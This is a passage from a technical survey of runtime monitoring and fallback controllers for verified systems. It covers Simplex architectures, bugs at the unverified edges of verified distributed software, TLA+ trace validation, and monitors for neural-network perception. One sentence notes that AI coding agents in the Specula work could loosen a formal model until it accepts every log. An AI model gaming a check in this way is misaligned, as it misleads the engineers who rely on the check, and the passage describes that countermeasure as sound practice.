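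For real systems, the computer has to round the sets outwards to ensure they include every reachable state. The rounding errors accumulate, so the calculation sometimes finds no safe region even for a sound fallback. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex skip this calculation and assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule.

### A braking car on asphalt and on ice

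A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback controller brakes fully, and the controller's proof assumes that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s². Under that assumption, the car stops within 20²/(2·6) = 33.3 metres. In general, a gap of d metres at a speed of v m/s is recoverable if d ≥ v²/12.

The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the car covers 2 metres. So the advanced controller may hold the car's speed for another period only if the gap is at least 35.3 metres. Accelerating at 3 m/s² requires 36.4 metres, because the car would end the period slightly faster as well as closer. Suppose the gap is 36 metres. The module accepts a command to hold speed and would reject a command to accelerate. One period later the gap is 34 metres, and holding speed again would leave 32, which is too little to stop in. The fallback therefore takes over, and the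 car stops 0.7 metres short of the obstacle.

On ice the tyres can deliver only 2 m/s², so the car needs 100 metres to stop. The module still correctly reads a gap of 34 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, and it still hands control to the fallback when its rule requires. The fallback brakes fully, and the car hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s.

No component has malfunctioned. The decision module's boundary and the fallback's proof both depend on the figure of 6 m/s², so one false assumption invalidates both. Simplex protects against any error in the advanced controller, but not against an error in the plant model that the other components share.

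As on the wet road, a monitor could detect the weak deceleration only once the car brakes, and by then the car has about 32 metres left and needs 98 to stop.

If engineers assumed 2 m/s² on every road, the fallback would be safe on ice. But it would take over whenever the gap at 20 m/s fell below 102 metres, so the advanced controller would rarely drive in ordinary traffic. Engineers could instead use different recoverable regions for different conditions, with 6 m/s² for dry roads and 2 m/s² for icy ones. On ice, with a gap of 35.3 metres, the car would then have to slow to about 11.7 m/s, as a sensible driver probably would. But the system would have to detect which conditions apply, which brings back the difficulty of the rain sensor. Brakes that lose a little force on every trip make this problem harder (see the section on slow drift).

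The module also needs correct values for the gap and the speed. If a neural network estimates them from camera images, the switching rule depends on that network as well (see the section on neural-network perception).

### Giving control back

The decision module checks each command independently, so the advanced controller regains control as soon as it outputs a command that would keep the system in the region.

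This can lead to chattering, which is rapid switching between the two controllers. Maderbacher and colleagues saw it in a simulation of two connected water tanks. Their advanced controller commanded a constant high inflow. When the tanks were nearly full, the module rejected the command and the fallback closed the valve. Water kept draining from one of the tanks, so the level fell a little, the module accepted the inflow again, and a moment later it rejected it. The tanks never overflowed, and the proof allows this switching, but it would wear out a real valve.

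The usual fix is hysteresis, which means using different boundaries for the two switching directions. On the pendulum, the fallback could take over when V is about to exceed 1 and return control only when V has dropped below 0.5. The drawback is that the slower or clumsier fallback runs the system for longer.

Whether to return control to the advanced controller depends on why the switch happened. If an otherwise useful neural network issued a rare bad command, it makes sense to return control quickly. If a new software version is faulty, the operators will want the old one to stay in control until someone fixes the bug. If the plant is damaged, the advanced controller was tuned for the plant as it was before the damage. The switching procedure of Wang and colleagues has no step for returning control.

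### Enlarging the region during operation

A small recoverable region also causes needless switches. Maderbacher and colleagues let the system extend the region at runtime. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the system outside it, the computer checks whether the fallback could still recover from the resulting state.

In the toy system, suppose x is 2, the upper end of the region, and the advanced controller commands "up", which would take x to 4. From 4 the fallback would command "down" and return x to the region within two cycles, so the computer extends the region to run from −1 to 4. The same command will pass next time without a further proof. Later the advanced controller issues a command that would take x to 6. The fallback has no useful rule at 6 and would let x keep rising past the limit of 8, so the extension fails. The computer searches for a *patch*,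 a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. It finds "down, down", proves that it works and adds it to the fallback.

They tested the method with a simulated racing car on models of the Formula 1 tracks at Spielberg and Silverstone. The fallback steered the car to the centre line, turned it parallel to the road and stopped. A desktop computer took about 20 minutes to compute the initial region, less than a second to compute an extension, and about 10 milliseconds to make an ordinary switching decision. The first lap needed many extensions, but the number later settled at about 40 per lap. When there is no time for a proof, the fallback takes over and the computer can do the proof afterwards.

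Proving a larger neighbourhood with each extension reduced the number of extensions needed, but more of the attempts failed. When each extension covered a small neighbourhood of the new state, 15,000 control cycles needed 2,945 extensions and the fallback intervened 123 times. With neighbourhoods four times as wide, the computer needed only 803 extensions, but the fallback intervened 268 times. Patching was far slower. Ten simulated laps with patches took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so the researchers recommend patching in a simulator before deployment.

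The researchers left out acceleration to keep the equations manageable, so the car in this experiment can change its speed instantly, and the results don't account for braking distance, which matters most on ice. The method doesn't require this simplification. But each extension of the region is proved in the same model, so if the model is wrong, the added states are as doubtful as the original ones. An over-cautious region also has some accidental slack that might absorb a small modelling error, and extending the region uses up that slack.

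### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback

In Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex, neither the complex controller nor the fallback needs a proof, because the decision module checks a complete backup plan in every period.

The advanced controller proposes a command, and the fallback builds a plan, which is a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and ends somewhere safe. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the system stays within its limits throughout the plan and would continue to do so if the last command were repeated forever. If the module accepts the plan, it stores the plan and executes the first command. Otherwise it executes the next command of the previously stored plan.

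Under the safety theorem, the stored plan is always safe, whatever the two controllers produce, if the initial plan is safe and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every new plan would also meet these conditions, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It guarantees that the system always executes the advanced controller's commands if that controller only proposes commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

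For some systems, a permanently safe plan is easy to describe. A drone can land, and aircraft can fly in circles that don't intersect. For an autonomous car, Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering to the side of the road and stopping, but in one real case that manoeuvre injured a pedestrian (see the section on the robotaxi).

The researchers tested the design on simulated robots that start on a circle and swap sides. With twelve robots, the module rejected the advanced controller's proposal ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, when the minimum allowed was 1.7. Checking a plan for seven robots took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, even when the check allowed for disturbances at every step.

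The larger test of Black-Box Simplex used a detailed simulation of F-16 fighters on crossing courses. The fallback was a set of neural networks trained to compress a table of hundreds of gigabytes from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system was designed for two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three, two of the aircraft passed 175 feet apart. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced detours that kept the aircraft more than 5,300 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

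Checking a plan by simulation takes computing time. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. In the scenario with fifteen aircraft, they start almost a minute from the centre of the circle. Simulating a plan that reaches past the crossing would therefore take about a second if every aircraft had its own processor, and about 15 seconds if one processor handled them all. Checks that run out of time don't endanger the aircraft, because the module continues with the stored plan, but they cause the module to override the advanced controller more often.

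The half-foot margin is possible because the check simulates exactly the aircraft that the experiment flies. In the F-16 tests, the module ran a single simulation of each plan, with no allowance for wind or modelling error. To allow for these, it would have to compute sets of reachable states, as it did for the robots. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model and argue that conventional control theory needs one too. That seems fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of the car on ice. The module would still simulate full braking at 6 m/s², accept the plan and store it.

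### Components that have to switch together

A large system often has several layered controllers, and whether one can switch safely can depend on what another is doing. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues derive each component's switching rule from assume-guarantee contracts. They demonstrate this on a simulated rover that must never run out of battery.

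A mission planner sends the rover from target to target, and a navigation component steers it there. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback orders a return to the last charging station the rover passed. The rover has no map, so the only route certain to be open is the one it came by, and navigation retraces its recorded path. The planner's contract assumes that the return takes at most (1 + ε) times the energy spent on the way out. Navigation's contract guarantees this only while navigation runs its own backtracking controller, so navigation must switch to that controller when the planner switches to its fallback. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching.

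With the contract in hand, they can derive the planner's rule without looking inside navigation. The planner turns back when the battery level B satisfies

B ≤ E + E₁₈₀ + E + (1 + ε)·F

where F is the energy spent since the last station, E is the most that the rover can use in one more planning period, and E₁₈₀ is the cost of turning around. E appears twice because the rover would also have to drive back whatever it drove forward in that period. In the simulation E was 2.032, E₁₈₀ was 1.524 and ε was zero, on a battery that holds 100.

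The rover turned back at a battery level of 29.07 and reached the station with 0.07 left. The rule explains why so little was left. If the rover used the full 2.032 in the previous period, the battery was at 31.10 when the planner last decided, 0.07 above the threshold of 31.03. The planner therefore let the rover continue, and the same 0.07 remained at the end.

The thin margin is correct as long as ε is zero, which requires that the motors and position estimates have no errors. The way back used about 27.5 units of energy. If soft ground had increased that by a quarter of a percent, the rover would have reached the station with no energy left, and any larger increase would have stranded it. Energy readings on the way back would reveal the extra use, but by then it would be too late for the planner to turn around sooner. An engineer who expects such errors has to include them in ε beforehand.

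### A fallback for a plant that changes

All these designs fail if the machine stops behaving like its model. To address this, L1Simplex (Wang and colleagues, 2013) and its successor, RSimplex, add a monitor that detects changes in the machine and a fallback controller that adapts to them.

The monitor uses the normal model to predict the plant's motion from the measured state and the command. The difference between the actual and predicted motion is the *uncertainty*. Some uncertainty is normal, and Wang and colleagues assume a known bound on it. When the filtered estimate of the uncertainty exceeds the largest value that normal operation could produce, something physical has changed, and the fallback takes over. The system also keeps the older rule of switching when the state is about to leave the recoverable region.

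The fallback subtracts the estimated uncertainty from its command. If damaged wheels slow the pendulum's cart, for example, it pushes harder by about as much as the extra drag. The cancellation is imperfect because the filter removes fast changes, but Wang and colleagues prove that the real state still stays within a distance ε (not the rover's ε) of where an undamaged machine would be. They shrink the ellipsoid by ε and switch at the smaller boundary, which leaves room for the error. If the assumed damage is too severe, ε becomes so large that no region remains and the method offers no guarantee.

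Wang and colleagues simulated an aircraft's pitching motion and tripled the disturbance to represent damage. They repeated the test 5,000 times from different starting states, and the monitor detected the change within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of the runs. In another test, the disturbance oscillated 150 times a second, faster than the monitor's filter could follow, and the monitor's estimate never crossed the threshold. They note that the older rule would still catch this failure when the state reached the boundary of the region, though recovery would take much longer.

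They also made the advanced controller issue random commands. The rule based on the region triggered the switch about 0.3 seconds after the fault. The monitor didn't react, by design, because it subtracts the effect of the controller's commands. An alarm from the monitor therefore points to physical damage, which is useful to whoever has to repair the system.

The guarantee replaces the old assumption with new ones. Engineers must know in advance how severe the damage can be, failures must not follow one another too quickly, and the sensors and actuators must keep working. The theorems also place no upper limit on the fallback's command. On ice, the fallback would respond to the weak deceleration by ordering more braking than the tyres can deliver. The car would be safe only if the engineers had included ice in the assumed damage, and then the region would be about as small as the one for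 2 m/s².

### A late fallback in service

The evidence so far comes from simulations. The best-known fallback of this kind in regular use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has flown on F-16s since 2014. The pilot has the role of the advanced controller. The system continually predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map around the aircraft's estimated position. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and gives control back to the pilot. It deliberately acts very late, because pilots who fly low as part of their job would not tolerate early interference.

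The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness in hard turns. This is good evidence that a late automatic switch can work outside the laboratory. In those flights the problem was the pilot, while the aircraft responded normally and the map and position were accurate enough. An error in the estimated position would put the predicted path over the wrong part of the map, so the system would time its pull-up for the wrong terrain. As with the car on ice, the warning and the escape manoeuvre would both depend on the incorrect information.

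## Verified distributed software that failed at its unverified edges

A proof about software that only stores and sends data also relies on assumptions about the operating system, disks and network the software uses. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington examined how well those assumptions had held in three formally verified systems.

All three were distributed systems, in which several computers store copies of the same data so that the service keeps running when one crashes. The computers keep the copies consistent by following a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Protocols are hard to implement correctly because messages can arrive late or out of order and computers can fail partway through a step.

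### Sixteen bugs, none in the protocols

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. IronFleet uses the Multi-Paxos protocol, and Verdi uses Raft, to make a group of servers behave like a single machine. Chapar stores named values and provides a weaker guarantee called causal consistency, under which a client that can read an event's effect can also read its cause.

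In each system, the proof covers a core program that depends on unverified parts. A thin *shim layer* connects the core to the operating system and the network. A specification states what the core must do and what it may assume. Auxiliary tools run the prover and report its result.

The researchers read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions they found, and guessed how each might fail. They then ran the systems with a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short, and made calls to the operating system fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

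The study found 16 bugs: eleven in shim layers, two in specifications and three in the proof tools. It found none in the protocols, although the search lasted more than eight months and specifically targeted protocol bugs.

Five of the shim bugs involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved resource limits. For example, Verdi's developers assumed that one read from a network connection returns a whole client request. A read can return only part of a request, and the server crashed when it tried to decode the fragment.

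The specification bugs didn't make the servers misbehave, but they weakened the proofs' guarantees. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to execute each client request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but when the researchers disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug.

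One of IronFleet's tools could report a program as verified when the prover had crashed. The tool read only the prover's first message, which gave the number of errors found, and missed a second message reporting the crash. IronFleet's distribution also contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed errors elsewhere. They also examined a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, their eight-month targeted search found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied.

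### One duplicated packet

In Chapar, each server sends its updates to the others with a record of the earlier updates they depend on. The receiving server applies an update only after it has applied those earlier ones. The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but Chapar's shim layer sent the updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, reorder or duplicate packets.

Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case with three clients on three servers.

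1. Client A writes "NA" under the name *key* and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" under the name *key-effect*.
3. The third server receives and applies all of these updates. The network then delivers a second copy of the first packet, the one with "NA".
4. The server checks whether it has applied everything on which this update depends. It has, so the update passes.
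5. The server overwrites "Request" with "NA".
6. Client C reads "Reply" from the third server, then reads *key* and gets "NA".

Client C can now read the effect but not the cause, which causal consistency rules out. The dependency check worked as designed, and it would have been enough on a network that delivers every message once. Chapar's developers answered that causal consistency holds if the communication properties in their model hold. They are right, but as with the proof about the car on the wet road, the guarantee does not apply when an assumption fails.

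This violation would have been easy to handle at runtime. If every server numbered its updates, a receiver could remember the last number it had applied from each sender, recognise a duplicate packet by its number, and drop it before it changed anything. Dropping the packet would require nothing from the network.

Lost packets are harder to handle because the receiver can't distinguish a lost packet from a slow one, and if no later packet follows, it has no sign that anything is missing. In Chapar, one lost packet permanently hid an update from a server's clients and could also block later updates that depended on it. The usual remedy is for receivers to acknowledge packets and for senders to resend any that aren't acknowledged.

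### A monitor inside the application

Sokolsky and colleagues developed a general method for such checks a year earlier, using the program that adds up distances from GPS points. They insert the monitor into the application's code, at the calls that read input. Engineers can call the input/output library that fetches the data, but they can't modify it.

The library can change what the application receives. For example, the first version of the GPS program never receives line breaks, because the standard C function it calls drops them. A monitor copied directly from the contract would require a line break after each longitude, so it would raise an alarm on valid data.

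That is why the monitor needs its own proof. Sokolsky and colleagues build and check it as follows.

1. A program analyses the application's code and replaces each input call with a step labelled by the type of data it returns. For the GPS program, the result is a cycle of one whole number and two decimals.
2. Engineers add conditions on the values, such as that time stamps never decrease.
3. For the proof, they extend this state machine with the effects of the library. The function that skips line breaks, for instance, becomes a machine that accepts any number of line breaks before each number.
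4. They check that the extended machine accepts every input stream that the contract allows.

This check rules out false alarms, but not missed violations such as the stream that lost its line breaks. The monitor's structure comes from the application's code, so data can never arrive in an order that the monitor rejects, and only the conditions on values can trigger an alarm. A stronger format that ended the stream with a count of its points would let the monitor detect missing ones.

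Engineers could also compute which streams the extended machine accepts but the contract forbids, to list the undetectable violations before deployment. Sokolsky and colleagues leave open how to tell which of these would lead to a wrong result. They mention that a monitor inside the library could check the raw input directly, but whoever writes it would need to understand in detail how the library works.

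### Comparing recorded runs with the design

Engineers now often start from the whole design instead of a single assumption. They write the design as a state machine in a language such as TLA+ and verify it with a model checker. They then record what the real program does and check whether the design allows it, which is called trace validation. The water tank's model monitor is similar, since it also checks whether some run of a model explains the measurements.

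*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) defines the test in terms of S, the set of finite runs that the design allows, and T, the set of runs compatible with the log, which may omit some variables. The log passes if at least one run belongs to both sets (S ∩ T ≠ ∅).

One of their examples is a manager that may commit a transaction only after every participant has reported "prepared". A programmer might simply count the reports. If one participant times out and sends its report again, the count can reach the total while another participant is still working, and the manager commits too early. The design never allows this, so the checker rejects the log. As in Chapar, a repeated message breaks code that works when each message arrives once.

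A more detailed log makes the check faster and its result more reliable. With 16 participants and a log of 90 steps, the checker explored 91 states when the log recorded every variable and event. When the log recorded only event names, one search method failed to finish within an hour and another explored about 557,000 states. The checker fills in missing values with any that fit, so it can accept a sparse log of a faulty run. Even so, it found the counting bug in less than a minute from a log containing only event names.

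Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried, though some were harmless, such as a design rule that was stricter than necessary.

The method is now part of ordinary software development in several places. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes its use on software behind one of Microsoft's cloud services. The program has 63,000 lines of C++, and developers merge an average of 16 changes a week, so the checks run automatically as the code changes. Together with model checking, the checks found six bugs before they could affect the live service.

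Amazon's engineers use a modelling language called P. According to P's documentation, service teams kept asking how to connect the design's specification to the implementation, since that is what they ship. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which compares logs with the specification after the fact, in testing and in production. Brooker and Desai recommend this kind of monitoring in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* but don't report how many violations PObserve has found.

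The closest sequel to the 2017 study is *TraceLinking Implementations with Their Verified Designs* (2025), in which Hackett and Beschastnikh automated trace validation for PGo, a compiler that turns a checked design into a running program. They found nine bugs, five of which came from false assumptions about the environment. Two of these assumptions were about the network, two were about timeouts, and one was about the failure detector, the component that reports which servers have crashed. The model assumed that the detector never makes errors. The project documented this assumption, but the real detector did make errors.

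After Hackett and Beschastnikh corrected the models, every property they had checked still held, so these false assumptions had not been hiding a design error. Another bug made the compiler swap the two arguments of an operator. The design also had them in the wrong order, so the errors cancelled out and the program passed its tests.

The checks are too slow to protect a running system. Logging slowed the programs by a median of 23%. The test runs lasted between 1 and 47 seconds, but checking a trace of about 20,000 steps took five and a half minutes. A clean result is also weak evidence. When the researchers put known bugs back into a key-value store, the basic version of their check caught them in 33% to 87% of the trials, depending on the set-up. The method also cannot detect a timeout that is set too short, because the design allows any number of timeouts.

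Writing a formal model of a system used to take experts months. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents, which wrote TLA+ models of 48 existing systems and found 249 bugs. The researchers reproduced all of the bugs in the real code and reported 89, of which developers have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. An agent can loosen a model until it accepts every log, so Specula also runs a model checker to catch overly loose models, which reach states that should be impossible.

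Some tools work on live systems. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) describes Ellsberg, which raises an alert when a program sends messages inconsistent with its protocol's specification. Cirstea and colleagues' list of future work includes blocking an unsafe step before it happens.

### Halting, rejecting and rolling back

An alarm raised from old logs can only help engineers repair the program. If a monitor checks a step before it takes effect, the software, unlike a moving car, can reject the step, as with the duplicated packet. A policy checker can likewise reject an AI agent's proposed action. Software can also undo work. PGo's programs run each step as a transaction, so a step that aborts leaves no visible effect.

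Microsoft's framework extends this to replies that clients have already received. The leading server replies before the other servers have copied the transaction, which stays "pending" until a majority has it. If the leader fails first, the transaction can become "invalid". Clients that need certainty can wait for the "committed" status. If a shop ships goods while the payment is still pending, a software rollback cannot undo the shipment.

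A halted server gives no wrong answers, but replicated systems exist to keep a service available. Nine of the eleven shim bugs in the 2017 study made servers crash or hang. In one of them, a Verdi server returned after missing more than 500,000 requests, and the leader ran out of stack memory while listing them and crashed. Fonseca and colleagues point out that the returning server could then crash each of the others in turn. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use. A monitor that halts a server on every alarm could cause the same kind of outage, because all the servers run the same program and may meet the same trigger.

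A smaller response than shutting down is often better. In the Microsoft framework, a leader that receives no messages from a majority of servers for a set time steps down but keeps running. If it remained leader, its regular messages could stop the other servers from electing a leader that can make progress.

All three disk bugs were in Verdi's unverified recovery code. When a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open its saved snapshot of the data, and if that failed for any reason, it proceeded as if no snapshot existed. A temporary shortage of memory was enough to make it answer clients as though their earlier operations had never happened. Refusing to start would have been safer. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study of distributed systems in which 92% of the catastrophic failures examined came from incorrect handling of nonfatal errors.

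Rejecting requests can do harm too. Many clients retry when a request times out or fails, so an overloaded service that turns them away may receive even more traffic. Brooker and Desai describe failures in which a brief overload leaves a system stuck until someone reduces the load far below its normal level. Amazon therefore deliberately causes faults to test how its systems respond, and ran 733 such experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale.

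## Judging whether a neural network's perception can still be trusted

In self-driving cars, neural networks do most of the *perception*, which means turning images and other sensor data into estimates of where things are. Engineers cannot prove such a network correct, so a proof about the car usually assumes that the network's error stays below some bound. This assumption is the hardest to monitor of those discussed so far, because nothing marks a wrong distance estimate as wrong, whereas a server can recognise a duplicated packet by its number.

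### An error that the car cannot measure

The car from the section on the Simplex architecture travels at 20 m/s and needs 33.3 metres to stop. Suppose its engineers assume that the network never overstates the gap to an obstacle by more than 2 metres, so they make the car brake when the reported gap falls to 35.3 metres. If the network reports 35.3 metres when the obstacle is only 30 metres away, the car brakes too late and hits it at about 6 m/s.

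To detect this error, a monitor would have to compare the reported gap with the true one, which the car doesn't have. If the car had a reliable second source for the gap, the controller could use that source instead of the network. When the network misses the obstacle altogether, there is no reported gap to compare.

Developers can measure the network's error before deployment, in a simulator or on recorded runs where the true positions are known. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) turns such measurements into a bound that holds with high probability and uses that bound in a proof. Such bounds tend to be loose, and the looseness accumulates over time. The paper tightens them by taking into account that a network's error varies a lot with the vehicle's state.

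A statistical bound on perception error applies only to the conditions the developers sampled. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes this explicit by treating the environment as an unknown probability distribution that produces both the training runs and the behaviour in operation. If the developers sampled only clear days and fog rolls in, the bound no longer applies, and the car has no measurement of its perception error that could reveal this.

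Another idea is to monitor the network's internal representations of its input, called embeddings. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes this for systems without an explicit state estimate. It cautions that two situations with similar embeddings may still differ in the respect that matters for monitoring.

The researchers discussed below took two other approaches. One group estimated from indirect evidence how likely the assumptions are to hold, and the other checked the network's output with a simpler algorithm that they could analyse.

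### Assumptions whose failure signals danger

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) takes the indirect route. Its monitors output a *confidence*, an estimate of the probability that an assumption holds given the measurements so far. The neural networks in its experiments are controllers, and perception appears only as a formula for noisy measurements, so the results are evidence about the method but only indirect evidence about camera networks.

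An assumption is called *sufficient* if a verification tool can prove safety for every run of the model that meets it. A sufficient assumption can still be a poor basis for an alarm. If the proof assumed noise-free sensors, the monitor would raise alarms constantly, mostly when there was no danger, as the water tank's exact model monitor would.

The assumption should also be *safety-relevant*, which means that breaking it usually leads to an accident. An assumption is safety-relevant up to e₂ if at most a fraction e₂ of the model's runs that violate it are safe. The model should also be safety-relevant up to e₁, which means that at most a fraction e₁ of the real system's runs that the model cannot reproduce are safe.

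Together, the two conditions give a bound on how often the real system stays safe although the verified assumption has failed:

Pr(safe | assumption violated) ≤ e₁ + e₂

The proof splits the runs that violate the assumption into those that the model can reproduce and those that it cannot. Safe runs of the first kind make up at most a fraction e₂ of all violating runs, and safe runs of the second kind at most e₁. If e₁ is 0.04 and e₂ is 0.10, at most 14% of violating runs are safe, so a correct alarm means danger at least 86% of the time.

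This bound limits alarms raised when there is no danger. The assumption protects against missed dangers because it is sufficient for safety, meaning that every run that meets it is safe. The probability of safety is therefore at least as high as the probability that the assumption holds. If a monitor never overstates the probability that the assumption holds, its estimate never overstates the probability of safety either.

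To find an assumption with both properties, Ruchkin and colleagues divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, run the verification tool on each box and take all the boxes that pass as the assumption. A model with more parameters can explain more of the real system's behaviour but is harder to verify, so they begin with simple models and extend them step by step.

### Splitting the assumption and combining the confidences

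A single monitor for the whole assumption is usually too hard to build, so Ruchkin and colleagues split the assumption into parts that existing methods can monitor. Together, the parts must imply the original assumption, though they may be stronger than it.

One monitored system is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Its proof assumes that the vehicle's distance and heading lie in the verified region, and that the vehicle and its sensors behave as the model describes. To check the first assumption, the monitor simulates many possible vehicles, weights each by how well it fits the measurements, and reports the share of the weight that lies in the verified region. To check the second, a program tests whether any permitted model parameters could explain the last four observations.

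Each monitor then needs *calibration*, because a confidence of 0.8 is useful only if the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where the monitor reports that value. Ruchkin and colleagues adjust each monitor's output separately, using runs for which they know whether the assumption held.

The proof needs both parts, so the simplest way to combine their confidences is to multiply them. If the position monitor gives 0.9 and the model monitor gives 0.8, the product is 0.72. The average would be 0.85, higher than the weaker confidence. With readings of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09, but the average is 0.5 even though one of the two necessary conditions has almost certainly failed.

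Multiplying the two readings gives the exact probability that both assumptions hold only if the assumptions fail independently. With readings of 0.9 and 0.8, the position assumption fails in 10 of 100 situations and the model assumption in 20. If the failures are independent, they coincide in 2 situations, so at least one assumption fails in 28 and both hold in 72. If a common cause makes the model assumption fail whenever the position assumption does, both hold in 80, and the product is too low. If the failures never coincide, both hold in 70, and the product is slightly too high.

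Wrongly assuming that two conditions are independent causes a small error when the proof needs both to hold, but a larger one when it needs only one, as with redundant sensors. Suppose each of two sensors works with probability 0.9. If they fail independently, both fail in 1 case out of 100, so the computed confidence that at least one works is 0.99. If they fail only when fog blinds them together, both fail in 10 cases out of 100, ten times as often as computed. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that assuming independence may not be conservative when assumptions share a cause of failure, as they do here.

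The monitors can also fail together, because they read the same measurements. Suppose the underwater vehicle's sonar reports ranges that are 5 metres too long. A vehicle 12 metres from the pipe then produces almost the same measurements as a healthy vehicle at 17 metres. The position monitor estimates the wrong position, the model monitor detects nothing unusual, and both might report 0.95. The product is 0.90, even if the vehicle has left the verified region. Calibration doesn't help unless the calibration runs included this fault. A camera network that consistently overstated distances could escape detection in the same way.

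### How well the combined confidence predicted accidents

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. The first was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. A run counted as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. The proof assumed the gentler of two hills and certain combinations of starting position and measurement noise. In 2,002 runs, they chose the hill at random and drew starting positions and noise levels that sometimes fell outside the verified combinations.

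The underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. It started 12 to 22 metres away, heading towards the pipe, and had to turn sharply. Some starting positions lay outside the verified region. The researchers recorded 194 runs in a detailed simulator, which the verified model only approximated. In a third of the runs, a fin could get stuck and limit the turn.

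Each monitor was scored on how well it predicted safety. The ranking score in the table below is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and how often the cases were actually safe.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: calibration error |
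|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position or starting state alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with the car, but with the underwater vehicle the product did hardly better than the position monitor alone. The Bayesian estimate ranked the vehicle's cases much better, but like logistic regression, it needs data from both monitors on the same runs, so engineers can't develop the monitors separately.

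The assumptions mattered for safety. When they failed, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%.

Overconfidence was a bigger problem. In the worst band of readings, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 0.18 for both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. For the underwater vehicle, this stopped the overstatement but raised the product's average calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the overstatement hardly changed, because the model monitor became even more overconfident in its highest readings. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety.

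The study measured only predictions. No fallback took over when confidence dropped, so the results don't show whether the warnings came early enough for a fallback to succeed.

### A simpler detector that engineers can analyse

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) checks the network more directly. Its authors looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier's cushion in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The paper therefore concentrates on one kind of error, missed obstacles.

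The design is a Simplex architecture for perception. The advanced controller is Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which uses neural networks. A second detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. If this detector finds an obstacle that the networks have missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the decision module triggers emergency braking.

The second detector can be much simpler than the network. To avoid a collision, it only has to find the line on the road that the car must not cross, without identifying the obstacle as a truck or a wall. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle causes needless braking, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the detector needs a strict limit on how far it overstates distances.

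The detector is an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which uses no machine learning. The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. The algorithm computes the slope between successive points that the lasers hit. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. When the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

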